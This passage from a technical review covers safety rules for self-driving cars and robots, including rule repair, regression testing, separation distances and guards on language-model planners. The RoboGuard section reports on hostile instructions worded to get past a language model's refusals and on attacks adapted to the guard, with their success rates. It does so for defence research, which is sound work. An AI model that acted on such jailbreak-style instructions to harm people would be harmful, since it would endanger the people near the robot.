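F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect rule scores 1. On code, AUTOSPEC raised the score of an expert's rule from 0.70 to 0.98 and cut false alarms from 31 to 2. On household tasks, it raised the score from 0.49 to 0.93 and cut missed cases from 35 to 3, but false alarms rose from 0 to 4. Revising the rules took at most five rounds and about 20 seconds of computing.

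Although Ma and colleagues present these as results on runs held back from the revision, the household figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, and the same final scores appear for the runs used to revise the rules. A separate experiment is a better guide. In it, they learned the rules from 70% of the runs and tested them on the other 30%. The scores were 0.96 for code and 0.84 for household tasks. In the household test, the rules missed about one unsafe run in nine, and one alarm in five was false.

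The score should be changed for driving use, because F1 gives a missed case the same weight as a false alarm. In the threshold example, a missed pedestrian counted as a thousand times worse than a needless brake. If a pedestrian rule often fires for people waiting at bus stops, AUTOSPEC might add an exception for bus stops, which would improve F1 but leave the car without the rule when someone steps out from one. The method is also limited by the conditions it receives, so no edit can make a rule distinguish a scooter from a parked bicycle if none of those conditions does.

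### Does a repair break something else?

The main objection to automatic repair is that the new rule may work in the replayed scenario but fail in others. For example, if a car nearly hit someone who stepped off the kerb, a rule to stop whenever a pedestrian is within 20 metres would pass the replay, but it would also make the car stop beside every busy pavement.

When Ma and colleagues replaced the logic-learning program with simple statistics, the revised code rule scored 0.48 on other runs, compared with 0.70 for the rule it was meant to improve. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

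*ADReFT* (2025) measured the damage directly. It trains a model to correct a driving system's throttle and brake commands when it predicts danger, and compares this with a simple rule based on the time left before a collision. The researchers tested both in CARLA on two driving systems, Roach and Pylot, with 200 scenarios that each system had failed and 200 that it had passed:

| Driving system | Repair | Failures fixed | Successes broken |
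|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Trained model | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| Roach | Simple rule | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| Pylot | Trained model | 78.5% | 2.5% |
| Pylot | Simple rule | 42.0% | 1.5% |

*ADReFT* subtracts the second percentage from the first to get an overall improvement of 85 points for the trained model on Roach. That is reasonable in this test, where failures and successes are equally common, but on the road failures are rare. If a system fails on one drive in a thousand, the repair would prevent about 90 failures in 100,000 drives, but it would cause about 5,500 new ones if it broke 5.5% of successful drives. That rate would presumably be lower in ordinary traffic than in these difficult junctions and merges. But to do more good than harm, the repair would have to break fewer than about one in 1,100 successful drives, if every failure counts equally.

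FIXDRIVE included the broadest test on other driving scenarios. Sun and colleagues switched on all 22 generated rules in 269 standard Apollo scenarios. Without the rules, Apollo finished 244 of them. With the rules, it finished those and nine more, and accidents fell from nine to eight. The car spent less time stopped but accelerated harder.

This is good evidence against large side effects, but 244 scenarios without a new failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1.2%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,100 would take about 3,300 such scenarios. Sun and colleagues don't report how often each new rule started in these scenarios, or whether the car still obeyed the traffic laws in all of them. They also don't say whether the 22 rules together still fixed the original eight failures, which matters because an active rule in μDrive can block another.

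Repairs to learned drivers raise the same problem. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) demonstrates a repair on a scenario from real driving logs not used in training, but one success is little evidence about side effects. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports a scene in which the score fell from perfect to zero after an update because the car left the drivable area. It recommends checking that old abilities survive before a new version replaces the old one. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), a driving score was 53.09 without two triggered rules and 51.57 with them, a small drop that may be due to chance. The researchers wanted to show that they could add rules without retraining the model, not that these rules were good.

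A *regression test* checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. A repaired driving rule needs several kinds:

| Test | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The original scenario with small changes to speeds, positions and timing | The repair fits only the exact replay |
| Every failure that earlier repairs fixed | The new rule undoes an old repair |
| Similar scenes in which the rule should not start | Needless braking and stops |
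| Scenes that also trigger another rule for the same setting, in both orders | One rule blocks or overrides the other |
| Ordinary trips | Longer delays and unfinished trips |
| Scenarios hidden from the person or model writing the rule | The author has tuned the repair to the tests |

*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes repairs that change a system's numerical settings or the order of its rules. These repairs need the same tests, because a new order can affect scenes unrelated to the original failure. A new detector can also affect such scenes, even if the rules haven't changed.

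The hidden scenarios become a weaker test the more they are reused. If an engineer rejects ten repairs because they fail the hidden set and accepts the eleventh, that repair may have passed partly by luck. Some of the scenarios should therefore be new for each test, and recent encounters from the fleet's logs are a good source.

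## Applying the method to robots

Robots also need rules with triggers, conditions and actions. Engineers can test these rules in much the same way as driving rules, but writing them is harder. A driving rule often starts from a traffic law, whereas few written rules cover what a robot may do in a kitchen. Household tasks are also more open-ended than driving to a destination, since a robot may have to make tea, sort laundry or find a pair of glasses. A care robot also has to touch people to help them out of a chair, so its rules can't simply forbid contact as a car's rules can with pedestrians.

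Many hazards depend on a combination of objects. For example, a metal fork and a microwave are usually harmless apart, but a fork in a running microwave can start a fire. A kitchen with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs, too many to write a rule for each. An author can instead label the objects with properties, such as "metal" or "damaged by water", and write rules about those properties.

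### An industrial arm that slows down for people

Factories already use an event-triggered rule called *speed and separation monitoring*, in which a robot arm slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a version in which a laser scanner monitors two zones. When someone enters the outer *warning field*, the arm slows in proportion to their distance from the inner *protective field*. It stops if they enter the protective field and returns to full speed once the warning field is clear. If the protective field ends at 1.6 metres and the warning field at 3 metres, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 2.3 metres away.

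The size of the protective field comes from a formula in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. In ISO 10218-2, the current standard for industrial robot cells, ISO (2025) incorporated most of that specification and included a binding annex on the separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as:

```
Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr
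```

To use it, an engineer needs to know how fast people move. The machine-safety standard ISO 13855 assumes 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand, according to Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Suppose a person walks towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The arm starts braking after 0.1 seconds and slows at 2 m/s², so it needs another half second to stop. The last three allowances are only examples:

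| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 m |
| Sr | Distance the arm covers before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | Distance the arm covers while braking | 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Zd | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.08 m |
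| Zr | Possible error in the arm's position | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Protective distance | 1.61 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, because the formula assumes that they keep walking until the arm has stopped. A slower arm stops sooner. At 0.25 m/s, it stops an eighth of a second after it starts braking, and the protective distance falls to 0.70 metres.

The method's inputs can be too optimistic. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that a person moves towards a slow arm at no more than 0.8 m/s, which gives a distance of about 35 centimetres. If it assumed 2 m/s for a reaching hand, the distance would be about 63 centimetres.

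They can also change after installation. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the required distance grows from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres when the system reacts 60 milliseconds later, brakes at only 1.2 m/s² and has 10 centimetres more sensing uncertainty. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person 2 metres from the arm was far enough away before but is now 86 centimetres too close.

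A fixed field must be large enough for the arm's fastest movement, so it often stops the arm unnecessarily. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) instead surrounds each part of the arm with a sphere that grows as the arm speeds up. Its safety stops added 11% to production time, compared with an arm that never stopped for people. The software recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds. A person can walk 16 centimetres in that interval, so the reaction time has to include it.

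A robot cannot keep its distance from a person when contact is part of the work, so ISO 10218-2 also allows *power and force limiting*, in which the two may touch as long as force and pressure stay low enough. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the standard now lists limits for 29 regions of the body and requires companies that install such robots to measure the forces. The standard distinguishes a brief bump from contact that clamps a body part.

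None of this was written for homes. ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products, places open to the public, and the hazards of moving a robot arm on a mobile platform.

### Checking a household robot's next action

Some household robots plan with a language model, which turns an instruction such as "water the plant" into actions like finding a mug, filling it and pouring. *AgentSpec* adds rules to this kind of planner. Each rule has a *trigger*, a condition called a *check* and an action called an *enforcement*.

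The planner works in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and chooses the next. AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after the robot has observed the result, and when the planner declares the task finished. It can stop the task, ask the user, make the language model reconsider, or carry out a prescribed action instead. This rule prevents water damage:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
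trigger
  pour
check
  !is_into_wettable_object
enforce
  stop
end
```

Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The software lets the robot find, fill and pick up the mug. When the robot is about to pour, the software checks the target against a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant. The laptop is not on the list, so the software stops the task. Like a restrictive ODD, the list also blocks pouring into anything its author forgot to include, such as a new vase.

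The choice of trigger matters here too. A rule that stops the robot from putting metal into a microwave doesn't help if someone has already left a fork inside. A rule that is triggered by "turn on" and checks for metal inside the microwave covers both cases, if the robot can detect the fork.

AgentSpec rules have no exit event, so a requirement to move slowly while a child is in the room would need a second rule to restore normal speed.

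### What AgentSpec's tests showed

The researchers tested 12 hand-written rules on 250 risky household tasks. Without the rules, the robot completed between 0% and 79% of the tasks, depending on the type of hazard, and with them it completed none. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The hazards in this collection are quite similar (the pouring rule alone covered 96 of the 250 cases), so the perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds of hazards. For driving, the researchers reused FIXDRIVE's rules, and Apollo complied with the law in all eight scenarios. But FIXDRIVE had produced those rules for the same scenarios, so the result mainly shows that AgentSpec can express and enforce them.

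They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, using a tenth of the household cases as examples. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but they also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would normally be the recall. The rules missed about 4% of risky cases if the recall was 95.56%, or about 29% if it was 70.96%.

Some of the model's rules were too broad and others too narrow. One banned pouring altogether, which would also prevent watering the houseplant. Another was meant to keep unsuitable objects off a hot stove but missed a kettle filled with wine. The model's driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. In one of the failures, the rule limited speed in bad weather only in the fast lane.

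The household checks use the names of objects in the robot's plan, so the tests do not measure perception. If a real robot mistook a closed laptop for a draining board, the pouring rule could let it pour onto the laptop. The driving rules build on μDrive, whose tests also assumed correct perception.

### RoboGuard: general rules applied to the current surroundings

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, avoid writing a rule for every action. Their guard, RoboGuard, starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. It applies them as follows:

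1. The robot maintains a map of the places it can reach and the objects in them.
2. A language model combines this map with the general rules and writes specific constraints in temporal logic, such as never going to a particular place.
3. Conventional software translates the robot's plan into the same notation and checks it.
4. If the plan satisfies the constraints, the robot may carry it out. If not, the software replaces it with behaviour that does.

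In one test, a real robot was instructed to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard produced no constraint and let the robot explore. Detecting a person triggered RoboGuard to add a constraint that kept the robot away from the person, though nobody had written that particular constraint beforehand.

The researchers concentrated on hostile instructions, which they worded to get past a language model's refusals. The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's instructions, which makes it harder to manipulate. They measured how often an attempt to cause harm succeeded:

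| Type of instruction | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Worded to get past refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Also adapted to RoboGuard's visible behaviour | Not tested | 2.5% |
| Also adapted using RoboGuard's internal data | Not tested | 5.2% |

The 92.3% is therefore a worst case, since the robot's planner refused nearly all plainly worded requests by itself. On the real robot, all 35 hostile instructions succeeded without the guard and none succeeded with it, though 35 trials are too few to rule out a guard failure rate of up to about 8%. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with the guard on.

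Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the guard's output plan always satisfies the constraints. Failures occur when the language model leaves out a constraint, for example because it does not identify a hammer as a possible weapon. Making the model reason step by step reduced the share of successful attacks in the office tests from 12.8% to 4.3%. The guard also needs an accurate map, because it cannot protect a person whom the robot has not detected.

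### Monitoring an action after it has started

A plan can be safe when the robot starts and become dangerous halfway through. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer that supervises the robot throughout. It checks whether the robot may perform an action and can reduce the permitted force or speed. It then monitors the action and can pause it, undo it or call a person. For example, if someone walks up while the robot is grasping an object, the layer pauses the robot and lets it continue once the person has moved away.

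They compared this layer with their own imitation of RoboGuard in 1,000 simulated trials:

| Measure | RoboGuard-style guard | Supervision throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked before they start | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during an action | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe actions that continued | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries | 38.3% | 90.7% |

The differences largely follow from how the researchers set up the test. They gave the imitation no way to monitor an action in progress, so it could only score 0%. For their own layer, they preset the chance of detecting a violation at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the robot's setting, which averages to 60%, close to the measured 61.3%. The trials show that the parts work together, but not how well real sensors would detect a violation.

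The comparison also understates what RoboGuard does. The real version keeps checking plans during a task and adds constraints as the map changes, though it does not supervise an arm that is already moving.

Qin and colleagues' layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it checked for people in just one of the four settings. With a 90% chance of detection in that setting and none in the others, the expected rate is 22.5%. Qin and colleagues describe this as a matter of calibration, but a rule about people near a robot should be active in every setting, because people walk into areas where nobody expects them.

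### When a robot should not simply stop

Stopping is the most drastic of the five ways of gating a car's plan, and on a robot it can create a new hazard. AgentSpec's `stop` prevents the robot from pouring water onto the laptop but may leave it holding a full mug above the keyboard. If a rule fires when the mug is already tilted, water will keep pouring out after the arm freezes. The robot should instead turn the mug upright and put it down somewhere safe. An AgentSpec rule could specify this as a prescribed action.

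Undoing an action can be just as bad. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, the robot undoes a grasp by releasing the object and pulling back its arm. This works for a box on a table, but a pan of hot soup held in mid-air would fall. For a fragile object, they suggest pausing until a person confirms what to do. The response should therefore depend on what the robot is holding and whether it is touching anyone. An arm that has trapped someone's hand against a bench has to release it, because stopping would keep the hand trapped.

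Legged robots have a more basic problem, because a walking humanoid would fall over if a switch cut its power, whereas an ordinary industrial arm can stop safely. Freezing the humanoid's joints mid-step can also make it fall. As Ding and colleagues explain, to stop safely it has to put its foot down in the right place and then keep balancing, which requires power and working software.

The work cell built for a Unitree G1 humanoid has a light curtain, a row of light beams across the open side. If a person or the robot interrupts a beam, the robot must come to a balanced standstill. The exit event is a person's confirmation, so the robot does not start again just because the beams are clear.

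The robot took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, partly depending on where it was in its step. Detection and communication delays brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the 3-by-1.5-metre workspace. The required distance is longer if the robot is walking towards the person. The researchers cut communication in 12 tests, and the robot stopped without falling each time, but 12 tests are too few to rule out a fall in about one stop in five.

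Existing machine-safety standards do not settle how a humanoid robot should stop. *Stop Category 0* cuts the power immediately. *Stop Category 1* keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's response to Stop Category 1, but a standing humanoid still needs power after it stops. In August 2026, they wrote that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed yet.

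Engineers also cannot show how reliable the stop is. Ding and colleagues cite a rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours for the two monitored switches that cut power in a conventional emergency stop. No comparable figure exists for the G1's balancing software. They mention a trained monitor that predicts when a humanoid is about to lose the ability to stop safely and intervenes beforehand, but its predictions are not guaranteed to be correct. For now, they recommend limiting the robot's walking speed to one from which it can recover its balance, and physically protecting people in case it falls.
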